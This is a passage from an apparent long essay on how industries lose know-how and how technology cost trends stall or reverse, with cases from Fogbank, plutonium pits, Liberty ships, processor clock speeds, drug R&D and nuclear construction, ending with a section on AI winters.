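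Polaroid film production was hard to restart even with the original machines and a small crew of experienced staff. The Austrian entrepreneur Florian Kaps bought the last plant that made the film, in the Netherlands, when it was about to close in 2008. César Hidalgo of the Toulouse School of Economics writes in the Financial Times' *How economies forget* that the new company still needed years to make high-quality colour film again. This was partly because of lost skill and partly because suppliers had stopped making some of the chemicals, so the team had to find replacements.

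Some of what the plant had lost was tacit knowledge, the kind that Rocketdyne tried to preserve in its taped interviews. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define it as knowledge that nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. It therefore passes mainly between people who work together. A manual might give the temperature for coating a sheet of film, but only an experienced operator can tell by looking at a sheet that today's batch needs a different temperature. A team also has knowledge that no single member has, and loses it when the members take jobs elsewhere.

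### Fogbank

The W76 is a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry on Trident missiles. It contains a material code-named Fogbank, whose composition and purpose are secret. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s and closed the production line in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended and the United States stopped building new warheads. In 2000 the government began a programme to keep the W76 in service for another 20 to 30 years, which required more Fogbank.

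GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is in charge of the warheads, had kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The only surviving facility was a pilot plant for small test quantities.

The NNSA knew all this and rated Fogbank one of the programme's highest risks. It planned to finish a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, to experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute that would be easier to make.

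The NNSA carried out each part of the plan late or incompletely. It stopped work at the pilot plant after 2003, when it moved the money to other weapons, and resumed in 2004. The new plant, due to open in March 2005, was about a year late, which halved the time for practice. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, so the site was out of practice at building plants as well as at making Fogbank. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. Late in the project, the NNSA also imposed stricter safety rules, much as regulators had done to half-built nuclear power stations in the 1970s.

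The agency had dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. In its review of an earlier warhead programme, it had warned against relying on the idea that "we did it before so we can do it again".

In March 2007 the NNSA found that its final batches of Fogbank were faulty. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead, due that September, was finished a year late.

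The Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had designed the W76, explained the fault in a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the laboratory acknowledged in the article that almost all the institutional knowledge was gone by the time production restarted. One of the raw materials used in the 1980s had contained an impurity that Fogbank needed to form properly, and the modern process removed it by cleaning the material more thoroughly.

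Fogbank is an odd example of tacit knowledge because nobody, including the original workers, had known that the impurity mattered. The old process kept working as long as nobody changed it. An exact chemical record of the raw material would probably have revealed the problem, but interviews with the retired staff might not have.

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, about 2% of the $3.1 billion then budgeted for the W76 programme. Only $22 million of that went on solving the production problems. Another $23 million went on reviving the substitute, and $24 million kept a separate plant in Texas on standby, partly so that the technicians who would assemble the warheads didn't lose their own skills while they waited.

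Sources disagree about how much of the trouble came from forgetting. GAO blames poor risk management, and points out that the new plant's one-year delay almost exactly matches the programme's. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a think tank, argued that bad planning mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained people. In answers the Center published, the NNSA said that retirements had complicated the work, and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

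These explanations are compatible. The agency needed two years of practice because it had forgotten the process, and it got only one year because it managed the construction badly. It had therefore lost the ability to make Fogbank, but only temporarily. Eight years passed between the decision to restart production and the first finished warhead, even though the customer could hardly refuse to pay and old warheads were available for comparison. A company with a less insistent customer might have switched to the substitute or given up.

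### Uninventing nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded that tacit knowledge was crucial to designing nuclear weapons. They drew on designers' recollections and the history of how the weapons spread. They partly disagreed with the view, often expressed, that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented.

The first atomic bomb project is part of their evidence. They recount in The Independent that physicists at first expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

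If much of this skill was never written down, that part lasts only as long as designers teach their successors. Suppose every country stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers died without training anyone. A government that later wanted a bomb would still have the physics and the surviving documents, but it would have to work out much of the engineering again. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that this would be more like reinventing the weapon than copying it, and that nuclear weapons would then have been uninvented in "an important (though qualified) sense".

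An American experiment in the 1960s seems to count against them. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory in California hired three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design and asked them to design a bomb from unclassified sources alone. They succeeded without a weapons designer to teach them. But they never had to build their design, and the engineering was what had surprised the physicists at Los Alamos. A simple bomb is also much easier to design than a warhead small enough for several to fit on one missile. The experiment suggests that a disarmed world could lose the ability to make sophisticated weapons and still be able to make crude ones.

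Everyone has known since 1945 that nuclear weapons work, so engineers trying to rebuild them would know the search was worthwhile, but they would still have to learn how to machine the parts. The writer Jonathan Schell argued that the knowledge that such weapons work cannot be erased. Some supporters of disarmament welcome this, because countries without weapons could still deter one another by being able to rebuild them. Christopher Ford, an American arms-control specialist quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, warns against relying on that ability. He accepts Schell's point but says that weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long break.

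Governments can also try to preserve knowledge they fear losing. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that weapons scientists in New Mexico and California were recording what they knew in a secret archive. Scientists at Los Alamos feared that without it, the country might lose the ability to maintain its weapons within 10 or 20 years. The archive did not prevent the trouble with Fogbank, perhaps because the people writing it were mostly designers and the people who had made Fogbank worked at a factory in Tennessee.

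*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament last. A country would also have to dismantle the materials, institutions and beliefs that support its weapons. This is a sensible correction, because a government that kept its plutonium, laboratories and reasons for wanting a bomb would have a strong incentive to train designers again.

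No country has fully tested the uninvention argument. Fogbank is some evidence for it, because the United States took years to relearn how to make that one material. But the United States still had weapons laboratories, experienced designers and thousands of warheads. The argument is about a world with none of these, where relearning would presumably take much longer.

### Measuring forgetting

Fogbank and Polaroid became known because something went wrong, while few people write about production lines that restarted smoothly. Economists avoid this selection bias by estimating how fast ordinary factories lose experience, which they call organisational forgetting.

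They start from the learning curve. In the usual version, every unit ever made counts equally as experience. The forgetting version, which David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, set out, lets old experience fade:

E(t) = λ × E(t − 1) + q(t)

Here E(t) is the stock of experience in month t, q(t) is that month's output, and λ is the fraction of the previous month's stock that the organisation keeps. If λ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing. The labour needed per unit is proportional to E^(−b), where b measures how strongly experience reduces labour. If each doubling of experience cuts labour by 20%, b is about 0.32.

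If production stops for a year, the stock of experience falls to λ^12 of its original level. A factory with a λ of 0.75 keeps about 3% of its experience, and one with a λ of 0.96 keeps about 61%. With b at 0.32, labour per unit would triple in the first factory and rise by 17% in the second.

Forgetting can also produce a plateau while a factory is working normally. At a constant output of q a month, its stock of experience stops growing at q / (1 − λ), because each month's new experience then only replaces what the factory forgets. That is four months of output if λ is 0.75, and 25 months if it is 0.96. To go on improving, the factory would have to keep raising its output.

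The best-known estimate comes from Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards mass-produced in the Second World War. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated that about 75% of a yard's experience carried over from one month to the next (λ ≈ 0.75), so a yard that stopped work would have lost nearly all its experience within a year.

Peter Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) used original records from the National Archives to account for differences in what the yards were building. It found much lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's range as 3 to 6% a month. That compounds to 31 to 52% a year, which is still a lot. The records evidently fit both slow forgetting and none at all, depending on how one models the learning.

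Workers at the yards may also have learned less than people thought. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, studied Calship, one of the largest yards in the programme. As output per worker rose there, so did equipment per worker, and the ships became more likely to develop fractures that endangered their crews. If extra equipment and hurried work explain much of the rise in output, the workers had learned less from experience and so had less to forget.

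Production of the Lockheed TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner, fell sharply in the mid-1970s and later recovered. In 2000 the economist C. Lanier Benkard used the hours of labour that went into each aircraft to estimate that λ was about 0.96 a month. Hidalgo adds that the cost of a TriStar rose from $20 million in 1975 to $29 million in 1982, but he doesn't say whether these figures are adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 80% over those years, so if the figures aren't adjusted, the real cost fell. Inflation doesn't affect Benkard's estimate because it is based on labour hours.

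Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski offered a different explanation for the extra labour. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of another airliner, the MD-80, while working for its maker, McDonnell Douglas. Clement (2011) describes in *Is forgetting a problem?* how they added strikes and parts shortages to the model. They also included aircraft grounded for maintenance, because airlines sometimes demanded parts for them that the factory had to take from unfinished planes. With these additions, the model followed the MD-80's costs closely and left little for forgetting to explain. Their result for the TriStar is weaker because they had no data on its parts shortages and used a substitute measure.

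They also looked at strikes, when assembly workers were away but managers stayed. Costs at both companies rose slightly and soon returned to normal. This is good evidence against very fast forgetting. After three months without production, a λ of 0.75 would raise labour per unit by about 32%, again with b at 0.32. But a λ of 0.96 would raise it by only 4%, so Benkard's estimate would also predict about as small and brief an increase.

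| Monthly λ | Where the figure comes from | Experience left after a year without production | Rise in labour per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Argote and colleagues, Liberty ships | 3% | 204% |
| 0.94–0.97 | Financial Times on Thompson's estimates, Liberty ships | 48–69% | 12–27% |
| 0.96 | Benkard, TriStar | 61% | 17% |
| 1 | The lower limit that Thompson allows, Liberty ships | 100% | None |

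The estimates differ so much because nobody observes experience directly. Researchers infer λ from whether labour per unit depends more on recent output than on older output. Anything else that raises labour per unit when output falls will therefore look like forgetting. A yard that keeps its workers on the payroll while it waits for steel uses more labour per ship, and so does one that switches to an unfamiliar design. Studies with more detailed records can separate more of these causes and have found less forgetting. Forgetting in these two industries was therefore probably much slower than the 1990 estimate, though the TriStar evidence doesn't rule out a loss of a third or more in a year.

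Most of these studies also can't distinguish workers losing their skills from workers leaving and taking their skills with them. David and Brachet could, because they had records of individual paramedics who attended injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. Ambulance companies did forget, and staff turnover contributed twice as much as individual paramedics' skills fading. The ratio may be different in a shipyard, where a job depends less on one or two people. But the finding suggests that a company facing a pause in its work should worry more about keeping its staff than about keeping them in practice.

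The equation is a poor guide to long gaps. With a λ of 0.96, a factory would keep about 0.003% of its experience after 21 years. Yet Rocketdyne restarted its Delta engine line after a gap of that length. The knowledge held in drawings, test results and retired staff had evidently not decayed by 4% a month. The equation also describes how much labour a product takes, but the question with Fogbank was whether anyone could make it at all. An industry can lose much of its efficiency and still make a product, unless it has lost an essential step.

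### The Saturn V, the shuttle and Concorde

NASA gave up the Saturn V before losing the ability to build it. The agency stopped ordering new ones in 1968, a year before the first Moon landing, because Congress was cutting its budget and NASA had enough rockets for the planned flights. It could have reversed that decision cheaply at first. But as production wound down, the workforce dispersed and contractors scrapped the tooling, and a reversal would then have cost hundreds of millions of dollars for the engines alone. The last Saturn V flew in 1973.

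To build the Saturn V now, a company would have to remake the tooling, find new suppliers for thousands of parts, many of them obsolete, and relearn the welding and assembly that workers once did by hand. Nobody has had a good reason to pay for that. NASA's Space Launch System, which first flew in 2022, produces more thrust at lift-off than the Saturn V did, although its first version carries less into orbit. It uses engines left over from the space shuttle and boosters derived from the shuttle's. NASA recovered most of the lost capability after 49 years by building on technology it had kept in use.

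When the shuttle retired in 2011, officials described the loss of American crewed launches as a short transition, but the United States had to buy seats on Russian Soyuz capsules for nearly a decade. Hidalgo uses this to show how hard it is to recover a capability, because NASA spent billions of dollars on contracts with SpaceX and Boeing, and in 2019 its auditors found the work about two years behind. But NASA wanted new kinds of spacecraft rather than a restarted shuttle, so the money and the delay partly reflect the ordinary difficulty of developing something new. SpaceX, the first of the two companies to fly astronauts, had never carried people before. NASA supported it with money, experienced advisers and a steady demand for flights.

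Concorde, the British and French airliner that cruised at twice the speed of sound, is a clearer case of a technology that people gave up. Only British Airways and Air France would fly it, so the manufacturers stopped after building 20, including prototypes and test aircraft, and finished the last in 1979. Both airlines retired their fleets in 2003. A crash in 2000 and a fall in air travel had reduced demand, maintenance was getting more expensive, and Airbus, which had inherited responsibility for the design, decided to stop supporting it.

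Engineers still know how to fly faster than sound. Air forces have done so throughout, and the remaining Concordes are in museums where anyone can inspect them. Keeping an airliner at that speed for about three hours at a time, day after day, with a hundred passengers on board, was a rarer skill. It depended on trained crews, a supply of parts and a manufacturer willing to certify the aircraft, all of which were lost after 2003.

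Returning a museum Concorde to airline service would require all of these again, along with an inspection of every system that has stood idle for two decades. Building new Concordes would make even less sense, because modern airports are unlikely to accept engines that loud. In January 2025 the American company Boom instead flew a small piloted test aircraft, the XB-1, faster than sound as a step towards a new supersonic airliner. The one-seat XB-1 is far from an airliner, and Boom does not yet know whether enough passengers will pay for the speed, the problem that ended Concorde.

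Demand for the Saturn V and Concorde disappeared first, and the ability to build them was lost as a result, as in Aiyar and colleagues' model of abandoned techniques. When NASA wanted to return to the Moon, it could set a new goal much faster than it could assemble a new workforce.

### Making plutonium pits again

The United States is rebuilding its capacity to make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, in large numbers. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made pits from 1952 to 1989, including most of those still in the American stockpile. Since then, the country has made only small numbers elsewhere. In October 2024, Los Alamos completed the first pit for a new warhead, the W87-1, that met the standard for use in the stockpile. The laboratory aims to make at least 30 a year. Congress has asked for 80 a year by 2030 from Los Alamos and a second plant in South Carolina, but the National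 Nuclear Security Administration has said that it will miss that date.

Unlike the makers of Fogbank, the staff of Rocky Flats left extensive records. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes in a Denver vault, filled with reports, laboratory notebooks, technical illustrations and welding procedures. Despite these records, pits have been harder to bring back than Fogbank, because workers must handle plutonium in sealed boxes, in buildings that meet modern safety rules, and the country had few such buildings and few people with the training.

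The records still help, since a new welder can start from a procedure that worked. But somebody has to find the right page among hundreds of boxes and then practise the weld. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes work on both problems in its national security magazine, in articles about its research archive and changes to how it teaches weapons work.

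## How often measured technologies slow down or get worse

Estimating how often technologies get worse requires cost records for many technologies, including unremarkable ones, because single cases such as Fogbank can't show a rate. It also requires a way to tell a real change in trend from ordinary year-to-year variation.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. If p₀ is the starting cost and μ is the yearly change in its logarithm, the cost after t years is

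p = p₀ × e^(μt)

and μ is negative when the technology is improving. Wright's law takes its name from Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aircraft in 1936. It makes cost depend on cumulative production, x, instead of time:

p = p₁ × x^(−b)

where p₁ is the cost of the first unit. This is the learning curve in its usual form, without forgetting.

The two laws give the same forecast whenever cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, because then μ = −b × r. For example, in the solar panel data used in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year in logs and b was 0.38. Multiplying them gives a fall in log cost of 0.121 a year, which matches the observed fall in prices.

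Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially, because only Wright's law then predicts slower progress. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Lafond and colleagues, using 51 technologies, also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. But production grew roughly exponentially in nearly every case and rarely fell much, so these records provide little evidence for distinguishing the laws or for judging what happens to costs when an industry shrinks.

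### Costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a forecast with margins of error. In their model, the logarithm of cost, y, follows a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is random noise with a standard deviation of K. Each shock is permanent, so after a bad year cost resumes falling from its new, higher level, with no tendency to return to the old trend line.

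A forecast for τ years ahead can be wrong because new shocks accumulate, which adds K² × τ to the variance of the error. It can also be wrong because the forecaster has misjudged the drift. An estimate of μ from m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and the same mistake repeats every year, so after τ years it adds K² × τ²/m. The total is

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Misjudging the drift becomes the larger problem once the forecast looks further ahead than the data look back.

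Suppose a technology's cost falls by an average of 10% a year in logs, with yearly noise that has a standard deviation of 15%. Cost rises in any year when the noise exceeds +10%, which happens about 25% of the time. Over ten years the expected fall is 1.0 in logs, which would leave cost at 37% of its starting level. The accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √10, or 0.47, so the chance that cost ends the decade higher than it started is about 2%, if the forecaster knows the average rate of decline. A rise over a decade, unlike a rise in one year, therefore suggests that the trend has changed.

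Forecasters have to estimate the drift, and if they use ten years of data, the variance doubles and the chance rises to about 7%. With only ten years of data, the chance never falls below about 2%, even at longer horizons, because the downward trend in those years might have been luck.

Two refinements raise the figure further. The forecaster has to estimate K from the same few years, so the errors follow Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the bell curve. Shocks also tend to persist. Farmer and Lafond allow for this autocorrelation by carrying a fraction θ of each year's shock into the next year:

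y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + v(t) + θ × v(t − 1)

A bad year then tends to precede another. With the preferred value, θ = 0.63, the variance of long-range forecast errors nearly doubles.

| Assumptions in the example | Chance that cost is higher after ten years |
|---|---|
| Drift known | 2% |
| Drift estimated from ten years of data | 7% |
| Noise estimated too | 8–9% |
| Drift estimated, with autocorrelation | 13% |
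| Drift and noise estimated, with autocorrelation | 15% |

The last figure is approximate because the formula for autocorrelated errors is less accurate when the record is short. Still, the estimated risk of a lost decade can be 2% or 15% for the same steady-looking trend, depending on how fully the forecaster accounts for the uncertainty in only ten years of data.

### Testing the model on past costs

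Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, beer, milk and many chemicals, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. From every possible past date for each technology, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

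The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice what independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it closes that gap. When they estimated θ directly from the individual records, the average was only about 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. So the higher value may reflect something else, such as trends that changed partway through. The model has no separate term for such changes. Farmer and Lafond accept that they happen but find that they are not large or common enough to make forecasting fail.

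Progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast at longer horizons. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, this difference could easily be due to chance, and few of the records are long enough to test forecasts beyond that.

The study kept 53 of its 66 technologies and set aside the other 13, about one in five, which showed no clear improvement over their whole record. Twelve of these had no clear trend in either direction, including crude oil, petrol and cane sugar. Only nuclear electricity became clearly more expensive; its log cost rose by 0.13 a year.

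Single bad years are much more common. Technologies that improve faster also have noisier costs, and Farmer and Lafond's fitted line implies noise of about 5.8% for a technology improving by 5% a year. Its cost would rise in roughly one year out of five even if its long-term trend stayed the same.

Solar panels happen to have the drift and noise of the worked example, with 33 years of yearly changes to estimate them from. Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than the 82 cents per watt of 2013. Their central forecast for 2023 works out at about 30 cents. The actual figure was about 26 cents, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*

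The same paper shows how a plateau can develop without any change in the underlying trends. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980. The rest of a wind farm's construction cost, including installation and permits, has not fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to put up. If each part makes up half the cost at the start, the total falls by 2% a year at first but by only about 1% a year after 25 years, because turbines make up a shrinking share of it. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar power, where installation costs have fallen along with the cost of panels, they forecast about $8 by 2050 and no floor yet.

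A forecaster who had only the total cost of wind power would see a gradual decline and might extrapolate it. Splitting the cost into parts gives an earlier warning that the decline may stop.

### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs through each second. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, begins with Intel's first microprocessor, which ran at up to 740 kilohertz in 1971. Clock speeds then doubled about every 2.8 years, reaching around 3 gigahertz by 2005, roughly 4,000 times the 1971 speed.

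Processor clock speeds then almost stopped rising. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *A decade at the ceiling*, a 2014 Intel chip had a base clock speed of 4 gigahertz, only marginally higher than that of a 2004 Intel chip. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2014 chip would have run at about 27 gigahertz.

Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* gives the arithmetic. Every two or three years, engineers used to fit twice as many transistors on a chip and get 2.8 times as many switching events from each unit of energy. They could therefore run twice the transistors 1.4 times as fast on the same power (2 × 1.4 = 2.8). Later the gain in energy efficiency shrank to a factor of two. Doubling the transistors used up all of that gain, so engineers could not raise the clock speed without making the chip run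 hotter.

Power use had been rising exponentially too, and it levelled off at about the same time. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that higher clock speeds needed more power than was economical.

Clock speeds rose steadily until the trend broke, so someone extrapolating from the speeds alone would have had no warning. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart from Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, took its figures for 2001–2016 from a 2002 industry roadmap. But people who looked at the physics could foresee a problem. ACM Queue (October 2003) published a calculation that chips would soon need a prohibitive amount of power if speeds kept rising by 40% a generation, even with aggressive cuts in voltage.

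One measure of the technology plateaued while others kept improving. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip, and the number of transistors continued to grow. But a program that can't divide its work among processors gains little from having more of them. Such programs depend on the performance of a single processor, which the National Research Council judged was improving modestly "if at all".

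### New drugs per dollar of research

*Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) counted how many new drugs American regulators approved for each billion dollars that companies spent on research and development. Adjusted for inflation, the number had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling around 80-fold in total. The paper called this trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

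The decline is strange because the tools improved enormously over the same period. Chemists could make far more compounds, and machines could test them far faster. Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes:

- New drugs have to beat the old ones, many of which work well and are now cheap. They compare this to a music business in which every new song must be better than the Beatles and the Beatles' records are free.
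- Regulators demand more evidence of safety after each scandal and rarely relax the rules later.
- Companies responded to competition by adding staff and projects, which raised costs more than output.
- Researchers put too much faith in screening huge numbers of compounds against a single molecular target, which may be a worse guide to what helps a patient than older methods were.

If new drugs cost more mainly because they must compete with good old ones, patients have lost nothing, and the rising cost reflects past success. If the industry adopted worse methods, it became worse at finding drugs. Approvals per dollar would fall in either case, so the decline is firm evidence that each new drug costs more, but much weaker evidence that the industry became worse at finding them.

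Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) that efficiency had stopped falling around 2010 and had risen since. American regulators approved 21 new drugs in 2010, 59 in 2018 and 50 in 2024. Ringel and colleagues attribute much of the rise in efficiency to better information, especially from human genetics, about which targets are worth pursuing. Companies also moved towards rare diseases, where trials are smaller and there are fewer existing drugs to outperform. The approval count therefore somewhat overstates the improvement, because a drug for a rare disease helps fewer people.

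In 2010 a forecaster had 60 years of consistent decline to extrapolate, a much longer record than most technologies have. A long record reduces the error in estimating a trend, but the trend's causes may not last.

### The dispute over nuclear construction costs

Nobody seriously disputes that American reactors became far more expensive, but people disagree about whether rising costs are inherent to the technology or specific to the countries that built it.

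Arnulf Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, argued that American regulation alone does not explain the rising cost of nuclear plants. France had a single state-owned utility, stable rules and a long run of similar reactors, which should have been ideal conditions for learning. Yet he estimated that the cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the early reactors of the main programme and the last ones. He called this "negative learning" and attributed it partly to France's move from a proven American design to larger and more complex ones of its own.

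Grubler had to infer the costs from the utility's yearly investment, because the utility had not published figures for each reactor. In 2012 France's national audit office released figures from the accounts, which showed a much smaller rise than Grubler had estimated. The reactors at Chooz, among the last built, cost nearly twice as much per kilowatt as the first ones, at Fessenheim. The last reactors, at Civaux, cost only about 30% more than those at Fessenheim. French reactors therefore did not get cheaper with practice, but their costs did not rise as sharply as those in the United States.

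Lovering and colleagues compared the costs of nuclear power in seven countries. They estimated that costs rose by roughly 2 to 4% a year in France and found that they fell in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

In a 2017 reply, Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Grubler objected that Lovering and colleagues had used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if a plant were built in a single night. A reactor that takes 12 years to build can cost its owner far more than one that takes five, even if the overnight cost is the same. They also objected to the inclusion of early experimental and demonstration reactors, which were small and expensive and so make later costs look better by comparison.

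Both objections are reasonable, but neither shows that reactors always get more expensive. Overnight cost is the right measure of whether builders need less labour and material, though the full cost matters more to an investor. Leaving out the demonstration plants doesn't explain why costs in China halved and then stayed level. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that large projects built on site often fail to get cheaper when designs and rules keep changing, and that a country can avoid this by repeating one design under stable rules. Because costs followed different trends in America and South Korea, a forecast that assumed a single trend for nuclear power would be wrong about at least one of them.

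### More research for the same progress

A steady trend can also hide a growing effort to maintain it. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split technological growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35% a year in logs, as Moore predicted, but by 2014 maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for chips therefore fell by nearly 7% a year. It also declined in farming and medicine, and for the American economy as a whole it halved about every 13 years.

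Their chip figures imply that each doubling of density made the next one about 14% harder. If the number of researchers had stopped growing, progress would have slowed steadily without ever reaching a plateau. The second doubling would have taken 14% longer than the first, and the eleventh nearly four times as long as the first.

One objection is that the extra researchers were not all trying to make transistors smaller. The market for chips grew enormously, so companies had reason to spend more on reliability, cheaper production and competing with one another. Some of the 18-fold increase would then be a response to larger rewards rather than harder problems. The decline could therefore be considerably smaller, but larger rewards would have to explain nearly all of the increase for there to be no decline.

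Another objection is that Bloom and colleagues define an idea's contribution in percentage terms. If each researcher added a fixed number of transistors to a chip instead of a fixed percentage, "research productivity" would fall even though nobody had become less productive. That is correct, but forecasts of steady progress are nearly always about percentages, so this is still the measure forecasters need.

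The cost data that Farmer and Lafond used don't measure research effort. Two technologies with identical cost curves could have very different prospects if one had kept a constant research staff and the other had needed to expand its staff 18-fold.

### Which technologies get into the data

Databases of technology costs overrepresent technologies that succeeded. Lafond and colleagues say that their data come from learning curves in earlier publications and are not a representative sample. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data on both cost and production, with no missing years. This rule excludes a product that failed after six years, as well as one whose factory closed for a decade and then reopened. Records of such reopenings would show how much know-how an industry loses when production stops.

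To see how much this can matter, suppose that 100 technologies start out, that 30 stall early and disappear before anyone has ten years of data, and that 7 of the other 70 stall later. A researcher who studies the survivors will find that 10% stalled, when the true figure is 37%. (These numbers are invented.)

Farmer and Lafond also excluded 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, judging each by its full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Nobody in the 1960s could have known to exclude nuclear power, and for decades American experts' forecasts of its cost were too low by about a factor of three. The measured errors therefore apply to technologies that went on to improve, and a forecaster who doesn't know whether a technology will improve should expect larger errors.

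The dates also matter, because much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book and so ends just before the 1973 oil shock raised the price of many chemicals' raw materials.

People are similarly selective about which trends they notice. *Metric selection bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people generalise from Moore's law because it was the most successful trend of their lifetimes. Anything chosen for its exceptional record probably benefited from luck, and will tend to look more average later.

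Newer databases only partly solve the problem. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) assembled records of 120 mature technologies to study how their use spreads. They are useful for this because their growth has had time to level off, but a sample of mature technologies leaves out those that never caught on.

Some errors instead make failure look more common than it is. Cost per unit ignores improvements in quality, so the records understate progress in products such as television sets. Reactors, drugs and clock speeds are also famous partly because they disappointed people, and a list of such cases would greatly exaggerate how often trends fail. Even so, the failures missing from the records probably matter more than the improvements in quality they leave out. One in 66 is therefore probably a low estimate of how often a technology's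 cost clearly gets worse, and one in five is probably a low estimate of how often it fails to improve.

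## Whether AI capability could decline

Developers can copy a trained model exactly, so a decline in AI capability would have to come from losing something other than the weights: the money to run the models, the chips they run on, the data to train their successors, or the skills of the people who build and check them. A company can also make the model it offers worse, by accident or on purpose.

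AI would do less if the best available model got worse. It would also do less if there were fewer chips to run the same model on, because fewer people could then use it.

### The AI winters

An AI winter is a period when interest in AI research and funding for it fall sharply. Historians usually count two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 into the 1990s.

Accounts of the first AI winter begin with a 1973 report by James Lighthill, a British mathematician. He concluded that no part of the field had achieved the impact its researchers had promised. The British government then stopped supporting AI at most of the country's universities and didn't resume large-scale support until 1983. In the United States, Congress barred the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, from funding work without a direct military use. DARPA also cancelled a speech-recognition contract worth $3 million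 a year because the system understood people only if they spoke words in a particular order.

The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the field as a whole kept growing in the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. On his account, funding cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, whose researchers later shaped how people remembered the decade. Even Lighthill's report had a narrow purpose, since the research council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory in Edinburgh.

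Membership measures interest in AI rather than what AI could do, and it could have grown while the most advanced projects closed. Still, a field that was losing its knowledge probably wouldn't have gained members.

The second winter was worse. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The best known, XCON, worked out the configuration of each computer ordered from the manufacturer DEC. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that companies had to hire new experts to keep the rules up to date. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this, and few other companies could afford anything similar.

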